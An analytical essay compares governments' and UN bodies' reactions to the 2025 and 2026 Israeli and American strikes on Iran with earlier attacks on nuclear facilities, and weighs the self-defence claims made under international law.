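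India dissociated itself from the Shanghai group's first statement on 14 June, when its foreign ministry said India had not taken part in the discussions on the text. The ministry pointed to its own statement of the day before, in which it expressed deep concern and urged both sides to use diplomacy. India buys weapons from Israel and has invested in an Iranian port, so it had reasons not to offend either country. But it joined the BRICS statements and then, in September, the Shanghai group's declaration at Tianjin, in which members condemned Israel and the United States by name. By then Trump had imposed heavy tariffs on Indian goods, so India's change of position may have had more to do with its quarrel with Washington than with a new view of the strikes.

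The Gulf monarchies showed the sharpest difference between reactions to the Israeli and American strikes. On 13 June Saudi Arabia condemned "blatant Israeli aggressions" against what it called the brotherly Islamic Republic of Iran. On 22 June it said it was following the American strikes "with great concern" and repeated its condemnation of the violation of Iran's sovereignty, without directly condemning Washington. Qatar regretted the deterioration of the situation, and the United Arab Emirates expressed concern. Oman, which had been hosting the talks between Iran and the United States, was the exception and condemned the American attack as illegal.

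Most of these governments host American forces. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at the American air base in Qatar, after giving warning. Qatar, which had only expressed regret about the bombing of Iran, denounced the attack as a "blatant violation" of its sovereignty and of the Charter. The other Gulf governments also condemned Iran more bluntly than they had criticised the United States, even though the missiles were not aimed at their territory.

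### Governments that would not judge the law

Britain, France and Germany issued their joint statement on 22 June but differed the next day on the legality of the American strikes. Britain's foreign secretary, David Lammy, declined in a BBC interview to say whether they were lawful, arguing that Britain had not taken part. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who had already told an interviewer that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for "all of us", said he saw no reason to criticise either Israel or the United States. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said he shared the aim of keeping Iran from a bomb, but that the American strikes had no legal basis.

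The joint statement did not indicate that France considered the strikes illegal. Joint statements in general can hide dissent or exaggerate agreement.

Japan also avoided judging whether the American raid was legal. Officials said it was too early for a definitive assessment, and the foreign minister expressed understanding for the American determination to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon. Japan depends on the United States for its defence, and ten days earlier it had condemned Israel's attack on Iran, although it knew no more about that attack than about the American one.

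Outside the Security Council, a few governments openly supported the American strikes. Australia, after first issuing a more neutral statement, said it supported action to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and that the strikes were such action. Argentina backed both the United States and Israel. Brazil and Chile called the American strikes a breach of international law.

### Counting the positions

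The Security Council's members spoke after both attacks, so their reactions can be compared directly. The table below places each third state on the Council in one category, based on what its delegate said at the meetings on 13 June and 22 June. The United States counts as a third state only on 13 June.

| Position in the Council | Israel's strikes, 13 June | American strikes, 22 June |
|---|---|---|
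| Condemned the strikes or disputed their legality | 6: Algeria, China, Guyana, Pakistan, Russia, Sierra Leone | 5: Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia, Sierra Leone |
| Expressed concern or urged restraint without a clear judgment | 5: Britain, Panama, Slovenia, Somalia, South Korea | 6: Britain, Guyana, Panama, Slovenia, Somalia, South Korea |
| Criticised mainly Iran or affirmed Israel's right to protect itself | 3: Denmark, France, Greece | 3: Denmark, France, Greece |
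| Supported the attacker | 1: United States | 0 |

The table shows much less change than the Gulf statements, mainly because no Gulf monarchy sat on the Council. Fifteen governments are also a poor sample of the world. Some of the placements are debatable, since Somalia joined a 21-state statement condemning Israel three days after the first meeting, and France called the American strikes illegal a day after the last meeting. The figures for 13 June come from a full record of the speeches, but those for 22 June come from summaries that may omit a brief objection.

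If every member of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation supported the statements issued in its name, 63 third states condemned Israel's strikes, including Palestine, which is not a UN member. Only the BRICS and Shanghai statements covered the American strikes, and those two groups together have 15 members other than Iran.

The gap between 63 and 15 overstates the difference in opinion. The Islamic organisation's ministers were already meeting in Istanbul when the American bombs fell, and had prepared their declaration with Israel in mind. Oman, Iraq and Chile rejected the American strikes on their own but are not among the 15. The 63 include governments that showed little wish to defend Iran, because the method treats a government that failed to object to a condemnation the same as one that drafted it. Iran had fought Syria's new rulers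 for years as the ally of Bashar al-Assad, and they said nothing of their own against the Israeli attack.

### A last chance to prevent a bomb

Israel and the United States made three legal claims between them. In its letter to the Security Council, Israel called the attack "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". Danny Danon, Israel's UN ambassador, had told the Council that Iran could have produced enough material for several bombs within days, and asked whether Israel should have waited until one was mounted on a missile.

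This was the argument Begin made in 1981, but with better evidence. The Osirak reactor had never run, whereas Iran already had a large stock of highly enriched uranium and had buried its Fordow plant under a mountain. On 12 June Iran announced another plant in a secure place, which must have strengthened the fear that the remaining targets would soon be out of reach.

The main objection is that the ability to make a bomb is not an armed attack, even an imminent one. American intelligence agencies had concluded earlier in the year that Iran could turn its stock into weapons-grade uranium within days, but that it was at least a year from fitting a warhead to a missile and had not decided to build a bomb. The window for attacking also depended partly on Israel's own opportunities. Israel had wrecked much of Iran's air defence in 2024 and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah in Lebanon, and it had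 apparently held back because of America's talks with Iran and in the hope of American help. A state that can postpone an attack for those reasons has had at least some "moment for deliberation", which Webster's formula from the *Caroline* affair rules out.

### An armed conflict already under way

In its letter, Israel also described an "ongoing armed conflict" with Iran, citing the missiles Iran had fired at it in April and October 2024. In its letter of 27 June, the United States called the Israeli attack the "latest stage" of that conflict.

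Israel argued that it could strike Iran when it chose because the war of 2024 had never ended. Critics thought the lull of more than seven months since the last direct exchange of fire was too long for that war to count as ongoing. The same argument would also have allowed Iran to launch a surprise attack on Israeli bases in May 2025. Governments that accepted Israel's argument would have had to accept that conclusion too, and none said they accepted it.

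Even a state that is lawfully at war may attack only military objectives. A government could therefore accept that the war was continuing and still object to the bombing of an enrichment plant or the killing of scientists in their homes. In the Security Council, though, speakers mostly did not separate the question of whether the attacking state was lawfully at war from the question of whether its targets were lawful.

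### Collective self-defence

In its letter, the United States relied mainly on collective self-defence, the right to use force to defend another state under attack. The International Court of Justice held in its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986 that the victim must declare itself attacked and ask for help. Israel had openly urged the United States to join in, so this condition was easy to meet.

The American claim of self-defence depended on Israel's. The United States could help Israel if Israel had been lawfully defending itself from 13 June. But if Israel had started an unlawful war, Iran had the right to defend itself, and no state gains a right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. American officials could answer that by 22 June Iranian missiles were hitting Israeli cities, which no right of self-defence permits. But bombing Fordow did nothing to stop those missiles, so it is hard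 to see how the raid met the necessity test that the International Court of Justice had applied in *Oil Platforms*.

In the same letter, the United States said that it had advanced vital interests by "eliminating Iran's nuclear programme" and had acted because "peaceful measures were exhausted". The Charter recognises no right to use force for vital interests. Washington's second claim was that it had tried peaceful means first, which Kirkpatrick had said Israel failed to do in 1981. Iran answered that it had been preparing for the next round of talks when Israel attacked, an objection that several third states had also made.

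Few governments that criticised the strikes addressed these arguments individually, and those that refused to criticise the strikes did not adopt the arguments either. Their refusal to criticise matters more for customary law than the silence after al-Kibar did, because this time both attackers set out their legal reasons in letters to the Security Council. A government that declined to give a view, as Britain did, was leaving a stated legal claim unanswered. But dozens of states said the strikes were unlawful, which makes it very difficult to argue that governments in general had accepted a new rule.

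### Iran's draft at the IAEA in September

In September 2025, Iran, with Russia, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Venezuela, submitted a draft resolution to the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna on prohibiting attacks and threats of attack against nuclear sites under safeguards. The sponsors wanted the conference to condemn the June strikes as violations of international law and to reaffirm that states must not attack one another's peaceful nuclear facilities.

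The general rule was already in the conference's earlier resolutions, which Grossi had cited to the Security Council within hours of the first strike. The condemnation of two particular attacks was new, and the agency's largest contributor had carried out one of them.

The United States lobbied hard against the draft. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that American officials had said the United States might cut funding to the agency if the conference adopted the draft and moved to restrict Israel's rights as a member. Members had reason to take the warning seriously because the United States had walked out over Israel in 1982.

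On 18 September, shortly before the expected vote, Iran withdrew its request for action. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said it was deferring the matter to the following year's conference out of goodwill and at the request of several member states. Iran had other reasons to avoid a confrontation that week. It was trying to stop Britain, France and Germany from restoring UN sanctions, a process they had begun at the end of August, and it had just agreed with Grossi on terms for resuming inspections.

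It is unclear whether Iran's resolution would have passed. Iran had won approval for a similar one in 1990 despite American opposition, but that text condemned nobody by name. By withdrawing the resolution, Iran avoided a possible defeat and spared governments such as Saudi Arabia and India from having to vote, with the United States watching, on a raid they had so far criticised only indirectly.

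## Reactions to the war on Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, five months after Iran withdrew its draft in Vienna, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time together. They hit about 20 cities and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. When the Security Council met that afternoon, Secretary-General António Guterres could not yet confirm reports from Israeli sources that Khamenei was dead. According to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, he also cited Iranian media reports that an air strike had killed at least 85 people at a girls' school in southern Iran.

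In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites and stopped within hours. The new war also damaged nuclear facilities, but the attackers had several other aims. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, told the Council that one aim was to dismantle Iran's missile forces, and he repeated Donald Trump's message to the Iranian people: "Your freedom is at hand." Iran's delegate concluded that the attackers wanted to overthrow his government. Other governments could therefore endorse one aim of the war without commenting on the rest.

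The attack again interrupted negotiations. American and Iranian envoys had just finished a third round of indirect talks through Oman and were preparing for more in Vienna. Guterres regretted that the chance for diplomacy had been "squandered", and China's delegate called the timing "shocking". But Iran's standing had fallen since June because its security forces had killed many thousands of protesters in January.

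### The first statements

Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours, in almost the same words. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, wrote, "We support the United States acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon." His sentence and Mark Carney's for Canada both endorsed an American aim, and neither mentioned Israel or called the attack lawful. Just Security called Carney's statement an "embarrassing about-face" after his speech at Davos on principled foreign policy.

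Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) collected other reactions from the first days. Combined with the speeches in the Council, they give this picture:

| Position on the attack | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Open support | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania, NATO's secretary-general |
| Support for the aims, with no view on the law | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand |
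| Distance without condemnation | Britain |
| Contrary to the law, but justified | Belgium |
| Unlawful | Spain, then Italy; France, which blamed Iran for the overall escalation |
| Condemnation | Russia, China, Pakistan |
| Condemnation of both sides | The African Union |

Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that they had taken no part, but then took different positions, as they had in June 2025. Friedrich Merz, Germany's chancellor, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect, and that "this is not the time to lecture our partners and allies". France questioned the operation's legality. Japan, which had condemned Israel's attack in 2025, gave no legal opinion this time.

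Belgium's position is the most unusual in the table. Its foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, acknowledged that the way the attackers had acted "does not comply with the norms" but called the operation "justified for global security". Most governments that support a strike say nothing about the law or claim that the law allows it. Just Security compares such reactions to the view many governments took of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, that an intervention can be illegal but legitimate. The comparison fits Belgium better than Germany or the Netherlands, which avoided saying that the strikes were illegal. The usual objection to this view is that it lets each government decide which causes excuse a breach, and future attackers will also believe that their causes do.

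Most members of the Security Council did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel, according to PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026). China, Pakistan and Russia condemned or denounced the attack. Colombia's delegate said that no state may attack another to change its regime, which comes close to calling this attack unlawful. Panama asked whether repeating the same action would bring a different result. Somalia, speaking also for Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, warned of a spiral of violence.

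The other six members, Bahrain and the five Europeans, directed their criticism mainly at Iran. Greece strongly condemned Iran's strikes, Latvia brought up Iran's support for Russia's war in Ukraine, and Britain's delegate urged Iran to end its "appalling behaviour". Only three members had responded this way to the American bombing in June 2025. Part of the increase came from the Council's annual change of membership, which brought in Bahrain and Latvia, but Britain's position had also changed. The UN's summary of the meeting may leave out a brief criticism of the attackers.

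Few governments with a seat on the Council or a stake in the war stayed completely silent. Those that did not want to judge the attack could talk about Iran's actions instead, because Iran had done much they could comment on by the time the Council met.

### What the attackers claimed

American officials gave at least three legal reasons for the war:

- Waltz pointed to 47 years of Iranian hostility and support for terrorism, which amounted to treating Iran's conduct as one long series of armed attacks.
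- Trump said that Iran was "going to attack first", a claim of anticipatory self-defence.
- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, suggested that Iran would have retaliated against American troops if Israel had attacked alone. He later retreated from this.

The first claim stretches "armed attack" so far that Iran could have made the same claim, since American aircraft had bombed Iran eight months earlier. The second needed evidence of a coming attack, and the White House did not mention one when it reported to Congress on 2 March. In Rubio's version, the danger came from a plan by Israel, an American ally that Washington could have tried to stop before the bombing of Iran began. Waltz also told the Council that Iran presented "a grave and mounting danger", which is a justification for a preventive strike, because a danger that is still mounting is not yet an imminent attack.

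Israel stayed closer to its 2025 argument. Its delegate said the operation was fully in line with the Charter, and officials defended the killing of Khamenei as part of an "ongoing armed conflict" with Iran. Just Security sets out Israel's probable reasoning, which was that Iran had kept arming its allies and rebuilding its missile and nuclear programs in places bombs could not reach, so Israel again faced a last chance to act.

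The doubts in that 2026 essay are more telling because the same lawyers had accepted the argument about a continuing war in June 2025. They point out that Israel had since reached ceasefires with Iran and Hamas, and that fighting had stopped or dropped sharply on every front. By all accounts the 2025 bombing had also set back Iran's nuclear program, so a weapon was further off. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war who had been open to defending the 2025 attack as anticipatory self-defence, saw no comparable justification for a new one.

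The same essay raises a bolder defence, a right of self-preservation that would override the ordinary rules. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades and had built missiles and armed alliances to match. The Security Council had not removed the threat. On this view, no legal system can require a state to wait until a fatal attack is on its way. The argument has some force against a rule that depends on a Council that cannot act. But the threatened state would judge its own danger, and Israel claimed this was its last chance to act only eight months after a raid that had reduced the danger. Israel told the Council that it had obeyed the Charter, so it did not ask other governments to accept an exception.

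### Iran's attacks on its neighbours

Iran retaliated on the first day against Israel and against American bases in the Gulf. In a letter to the Security Council, it claimed self-defence under Article 51. Its delegate declared all "bases, facilities and assets" of hostile forces in the region legitimate targets, but promised that Iran would respect its neighbours' sovereignty and interests. Debris from an intercepted missile had already killed a civilian in the United Arab Emirates.

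The attacks led to two competing complaints before the UN Security Council met. Bahrain asked for a briefing about Iran's strikes on several countries. China and Russia wanted an emergency meeting about what they called "unprovoked and reckless" aggression by the United States and Israel, according to Security Council Report (2026). Britain, which held the presidency in February, scheduled one meeting to cover both.

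Bahrain spoke there for the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). In June 2025 they had condemned Israel's attack on Iran as a dangerous precedent. This time they said, "We hold the Government of Iran fully responsible," and rejected any attempt to justify the Iranian strikes. Oman, a GCC member that had mediated the talks interrupted by the war, soon came under Iranian attack as well. The Arab League's observer criticised Israel for bombing Iran over nuclear weapons while staying outside the NPT itself, but he also called Iran's attacks on Arab states unprovoked.

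If the first attack was unlawful, Iran could defend itself against the United States and Israel, but it could not hit homes and ports in Gulf countries that had not attacked it. Iran's delegate had said that the host governments did not control the American bases. If so, those governments were less to blame for what the Americans did there, and Iran had less excuse for firing into their territory.

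### Resolution 2817 and the Russian draft

On 11 March the Security Council adopted resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The Council condemned "in the strongest terms" Iran's attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, particularly those on residential areas and civilian objects. It also demanded that Iran stop interfering with merchant shipping and supporting armed groups across the region. Bahrain drafted the text and led the negotiations, and its representative said that nearly 140 states had co-sponsored it (United Nations, *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2817 (2026) Condemning Iran’s ‘Egregious Attacks’ against Neighbours*, 2026). The United States, which held the Council presidency in March, called that number a record.

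Council members condemned Iran's response without condemning the attack that had provoked it. China's delegate complained that the resolution did not reflect the "root cause" of the conflict in a balanced way, and said that the United States and Israel had struck without the Council's authorisation and must stop. Russia's delegate said that anyone who read the resolution without context would think Iran had bombed its neighbours out of pure malice. He also feared that the attackers would treat the resolution as permission to continue. Iran's delegate called it a "manifest injustice" against the war's main victim.

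Several governments that voted in favour also had reservations. Pakistan said beforehand that it would also support a Russian alternative. Liberia, speaking also for Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that the Council must not endorse readings of Article 51 that go beyond the Charter's core principles. That warning applies to Washington's claim of self-defence at least as much as to Iran's. Colombia voted for the resolution less than two weeks after warning against "selective interpretations" of self-defence. The 13 votes therefore show wide agreement that Iran had no right to attack its neighbours, but much less agreement about who was to blame for the war.

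China and Russia could have vetoed the resolution. They probably let it pass because a veto would have offended seven Arab governments that were under attack. China stressed that others must fully respect the Gulf states' sovereignty.

Russia then put its own draft to a vote. The text was meant to end the fighting and deliberately named no party to the conflict. It failed, with China, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia voting for it, Latvia and the United States voting against, and nine members abstaining. Because the draft fell short of the nine votes it needed, the American vote did not count as a veto.

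Few of the members that withheld support objected to peace itself. France, which abstained, said the draft ignored Iran's "overwhelming responsibility" for the escalation, and Bahrain thought its general tone obscured the danger. Latvia called it cynical for Russia to sponsor such a text while its forces were attacking Ukraine. Russia's decision to name no one made the draft easier to accept for governments that did not want to accuse Washington, but it also left out Iran, the only party most members were ready to accuse. The sponsors of the unused draft of June 2025 had also named no attacker, but Iran had then barely fired at anyone except Israel.

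A UN Security Council resolution condemning the February attack had almost no chance of passing, since the United States had taken part in the attack and could veto the resolution.

### What governments did

The states hosting American forces had the most to lose. At the start of July, Kuwait's delegate told the Council that his country had not let anyone use its territory, airspace or waters to attack another state. He had a legal reason to say so, because under a definition the General Assembly adopted in 1974, a state that lets another use its territory for an act of aggression also commits aggression.

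Staying out of the attack on Iran did not protect Kuwait. Its delegate counted 893 drone attacks and 873 ballistic-missile attacks on the country since the war began, while Bahrain reported 605 drones and 203 missiles. Both sets of figures are the governments' own, as recorded in the United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge, as Security Council Meets* (2026). Bahrain's foreign minister said a drone had struck an ammonia tank in a crowded residential district, though the operators had already emptied it. Other civilian targets included Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Iran's delegate replied that the American bases made their hosts vulnerable. Hosting a base therefore carried much the same risk for a Gulf government whether or not it allowed the Americans to attack from there.

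Jordan also came under attack in June, when Iran fired at it, Bahrain and Kuwait after a new round of American air strikes, according to WPLG's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). An attack in Jordan on 17 July killed two American soldiers.

Spain was the first European Union member to speak strongly against the operation, and Trump threatened it with sanctions. The EU declared solidarity with Spain, but Just Security interpreted this as a response to the threat, not an endorsement of Spain's legal view. Other European governments could see that they might face similar threats if they gave a plain legal judgment.

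Britain and France distanced themselves from the attack in their statements, but after Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, they led a multinational naval mission there that they described as defensive. By then, China and Russia had vetoed a separate draft resolution encouraging states to deter interference with shipping in the strait. Pakistan condemned the attack on Iran and also voted to condemn Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, but both sides still accepted it as a mediator. Qatar hosted talks even though Iran had fired on it.

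### The strike on Darkhovin

An April ceasefire reduced the fighting, and in June Pakistan brokered a memorandum of understanding between the United States and Iran, but neither lasted. Late that month, drones hit two ships in or near the strait, the United States bombed Iran's coast, and Iran fired at American bases in Kuwait and Bahrain. By mid-July, the United States was bombing Iran every night.

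On 19 July Iran's atomic energy organisation said American strikes had hit Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in the south-west. It called an attack on a peaceful facility under safeguards "a clear violation of international law" (Dincel, 2026, *Iran says US attack targeted nuclear power plant under construction*).

US Central Command did not list Darkhovin among its targets after the eighth night of strikes. It named air defences, coastal surveillance, ships, missile and drone stores and Revolutionary Guards sites, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA reviews Iranian nuclear site after US strike* (2026). But Axios had reported that Trump was considering attacks on nuclear facilities, including unfinished ones. The United States very probably hit Darkhovin, though the accusation came from Iran.

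The IAEA said the same day that it was looking into the reports and had contacted Iran. It said the plant was at a very early stage and had held no nuclear material when inspectors last visited, so it expected no danger from radiation. Rafael Grossi, the director-general, accused nobody and repeated his call for "military restraint in the vicinity of all nuclear-related sites" (The Tribune, *IAEA looking into reports of an overnight attack*, 2026).

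Iran wanted more, and the next day its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Grossi and the Board of Governors should condemn "the U.S. crime", according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026). Iran's demand had precedents in the Board's condemnation of the raid on Osirak, another unfinished reactor, and the General Conference's 1985 resolution. But the agency had declined to take up the 1984 attack on Bushehr, which was then unfinished and empty.

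Grossi had a practical reason to be more outspoken about other targets than about Darkhovin. Earlier in July, according to Outlook India's *IAEA Investigating Reported Attack On Iran's Darkhovin Nuclear Site*, American forces had struck at the perimeter of the Bushehr power plant, which has a working reactor. In May he had warned the Security Council that hitting such a plant, or even just the power lines that supply it, could release a great deal of radioactivity. He could give that warning on safety grounds without judging the war. Darkhovin had no radioactive material to release, so he could say little more about it without taking sides while he needed Iran to let his inspectors back in.

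### The disputes of September

UN and IAEA members voted repeatedly on Iran during the year. The main decisions dealt with its conduct:

| Date in 2026 | Body | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Security Council | Condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbours (resolution 2817) | Adopted, 13–0 with 2 abstentions |
| 11 March | Security Council | Russian draft on ending the fighting | Failed, 4–2 with 9 abstentions |
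| Between March and June | Security Council | Encourage states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | Vetoed by China and Russia |
| June | IAEA Board | Tell Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it | Adopted |
| 9 September | IAEA Board | Report Iran to the Security Council | Adopted, 23–3 with 8 abstentions |
| 17 September | Security Council | Extend the panel monitoring sanctions on Iran | Vetoed by China and Russia, 11–2 with 2 abstentions |

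The September referral rested on two complaints. The older was the non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025, which the Arms Control Association mistakenly dates to June 2026. The newer was that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites or accounted for its enriched uranium. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believed more than 200 kilograms remained at one site.

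Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged plants "materially impossible". Bombed buildings are dangerous, but Iran could have sent the agency a written declaration without letting anyone into them. It did have reason to fear that an exact account of the surviving material would help the Americans choose their next targets. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, later said that the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that it was also withholding access to gain leverage in negotiations.

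The United States had proposed the referral with Britain, France and Germany, and so was demanding that Iran open for inspection sites that it had helped to bomb. The US ambassador said on behalf of all four that safeguards obligations "are not optional". China and Russia said in a joint statement with Iran that the decision had no legal basis. The referral won four more votes than the finding of June 2025. There is no sign that a second bombing campaign had made members less willing to act against Iran, although the Board's membership had changed between the two votes, so they do not measure how individual governments' views changed.

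Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expected the UN Security Council to do little. He called the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the Council "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Eight days later, China and Russia's actions on a related question supported his view.

The veto of 17 September stemmed from a dispute over whether UN sanctions on Iran were still in force. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany had triggered a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal that restores old sanctions if Iran breaks its commitments. They and the United States said the sanctions had returned in late September. China and Russia argued that the three countries had used the clause improperly, and that the sanctions had ended permanently when the resolution endorsing the deal expired on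 18 October 2025.

The American draft would have kept a panel of experts for another year to report on sanctions breaches. It received 11 votes, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that Russia objected even to the agenda, arguing that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. The American delegate accused Russia and China of wanting to hide forbidden military cooperation with Iran.

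The veto had less practical effect than the speakers suggested, because the panel had never started work. China and Russia had rejected all eight candidates that the UN Secretariat proposed in April, and the committee the panel was meant to assist had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member. France said it would study other ways to enforce them, and Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions the monitoring team that a group of states set up outside the Council after Russia ended a similar panel on North Korea. Because the permanent members disagreed about whether the sanctions were still legally binding, each UN member had to decide for itself.

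### The stalemate at the end of the year

In July, Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, told the Security Council that the IAEA had lost its "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's nuclear program because of the war, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in New York in September without a result. On 18 November, Grossi told the Board that Iran had given the agency no information about its declared nuclear material, or access to it, since June 2025. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr plant in September but had not returned to the bombed sites. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that Iran told the agency inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended.

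The fighting also became harder for other governments to follow. In November, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) relayed an NBC News report that the two sides were still exchanging limited strikes, most of which neither had announced. Third states therefore had little to respond to. When American aircraft hit a missile launcher on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, an unnamed military official called the strike self-defence against attacks on American personnel. This claim was more conventional than any the administration had made in February, but it covered only the latest exchange and did not address who began the war.

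By December, Trump said he no longer wanted a deal, the United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran was still obstructing the strait, according to Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*. Guterres, who had condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation on the first day, said on 1 December that the American decision to attack was a "clear miscalculation" and that the attack should not have happened. He called Iran's bombing of countries across the region unacceptable. In the remarks quoted by The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026), he cited international law in criticizing Iran over freedom of navigation, but faulted the United States for poor judgment. He suggested that Iran might keep some enrichment in return for guaranteeing free passage through the strait, though he thought the impasse would probably last a long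 time.

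## What explains the differences between the reactions

Diplomats and scholars have explained the uneven reactions to strikes on nuclear programs in several ways. A permanent member of the Security Council may have shielded the attacker, and some governments may have feared the attacker or depended on it. The target may have lost sympathy by breaking its safeguards obligations. The attacker may have kept quiet about the strike, or struck during a war, when one more raid attracts little notice. Outsiders harmed in the fighting may have blamed whichever side harmed them.

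Each of these explanations fits at least one case, but the strikes differ in so many ways that an explanation can fit a single case by chance. Comparing strikes that were alike in most respects is more informative. The table covers the main unilateral strikes since 1980 and omits the 1991 bombing of Tuwaitha because the Security Council had authorised force. The veto column gives the position of the permanent member closest to the attacker. The last two columns include only reactions to the strike itself, not to the target's retaliation.

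| Strike | Attacker | Veto-holder's stance | Target's safeguards standing | Acknowledged? | War or peace | Harm to third states | Strongest collective reaction | Penalty imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, September 1980 | Iran | None took up the raid | Inspected, no breach found | Unclear; Iraq later blamed Israel | War | None reported | None | None |
| Osirak, June 1981 | Israel | US voted to condemn | Inspected, no breach found | Yes, the next day | Peace, though Israel disputed this | French technician killed | Unanimous Security Council condemnation | Two-month halt to US aircraft deliveries; IAEA aid cut |
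| Bushehr, 1984–88 | Iraq | None took up Iran's complaints | Not under safeguards when the raids began | Denied | War | Little | IAEA resolution naming no attacker | None |
| Iraqi sites, 1993 and 1998 | US, with Britain in 1998 | Attackers could veto | In breach | Yes | Disputed ceasefire | Little | None | Russia recalled two ambassadors in 1998 |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Israel | US kept silent | Undeclared reactor | Not until 2018 | No open fighting | Fuel tanks fell in Turkey | Non-Aligned summit's condemnation, 2012 | None |
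| Iran, 13 June 2025 | Israel | US defended Israel | Found in breach the day before | Yes | Disputed | Iraqi airspace used | Condemnation by groups covering 63 third states | None |
| Iran, 22 June 2025 | US | Attacker could veto | In breach | Yes | War | Iranian missiles fired at a base in Qatar | Condemnation by the Shanghai group | None |
| Iran, from 28 February 2026 | US and Israel | Attacker could veto | In breach, bombed sites closed to inspectors | Yes | Ceasefire since June 2025 | Iranian attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan | African Union condemnation of both sides | None |
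| Darkhovin, July 2026 | US, according to Iran | Attacker could veto | Site under safeguards, according to Iran; Iran in breach | No | War | None reported | None | None |

### What the veto explains

The United States could have vetoed the condemnation of the Osirak raid in 1981, but it negotiated the wording and voted in favour. The Security Council has not voted since then on a text condemning any of the strikes in the table. The prospect of a veto may have discouraged sponsors, although governments often force a vote on a draft they expect to fail so that a permanent member has to block it in public, as they repeatedly did to the United States over Gaza. The sponsors of the June 2025 draft may have held back because they lacked the nine votes they needed.

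The war of 2026 also casts doubt on the veto as an explanation. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Dannenbaum and Hamilton, 2026) argues that the United States and Israel could not have won nine Security Council votes to authorise the attack, even without a veto. That is very likely right, but judging by the speeches on the first day, opponents of the attack could not have won nine votes to condemn it either. Most members wanted neither to approve the war nor to condemn the attackers, and abolishing the veto would not have changed that.

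The Security Council veto better explains why attackers face so little punishment. Iraq gave up its demand for sanctions in 1981 because the United States would have blocked them, and the Council has not penalised any attacker in the table. The United States has also protected Israel at the IAEA, where it has no veto, by walking out and suspending its participation in the 1980s.

### The same reactor in 1980 and 1981

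Iran and Israel bombed the same Iraqi reactor eight months apart, but the Security Council condemned only Israel. Iraq's safeguards record was equally good both times, so a good record alone does not lead other governments to defend a state that is attacked. An attacker's unpopularity is also not enough to bring condemnation, since Iran had few friends in either Cold War camp in 1980.

The best remaining explanation is the war between Iran and Iraq. Governments could treat Iran's raid as one incident in a conflict that Iraq had started the week before, whereas Israel's attack was not part of such a conflict. The reactions to Bushehr support this explanation, since governments still tended to treat the raids there as part of the war despite years of Iranian complaints.

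But the two Osirak raids also differed in other ways. Israel wrecked the reactor in 1981, whereas Iran had barely damaged it in 1980. Israel also killed a Frenchman, publicly took responsibility and promised to do the same again. Iraq asked for a Council meeting in 1981 but had not asked for one about the reactor in 1980. Bushehr is an imperfect test of the war explanation too, because Iraq denied the attacks there and the plant was not under safeguards when they began.

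### The same attacker in 1981 and 2007

Israel destroyed unfinished reactors in two Arab countries, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, with no open fighting under way in either case. Hostility to Israel therefore cannot explain the difference in reactions unless it had faded by 2007, and there is little sign of that in the General Assembly's regular votes against Israel. Consistent legal principle cannot explain the difference either, because neither Iraq nor Syria was about to attack, and a government that applied Britain's 1981 test would have had to condemn both raids.

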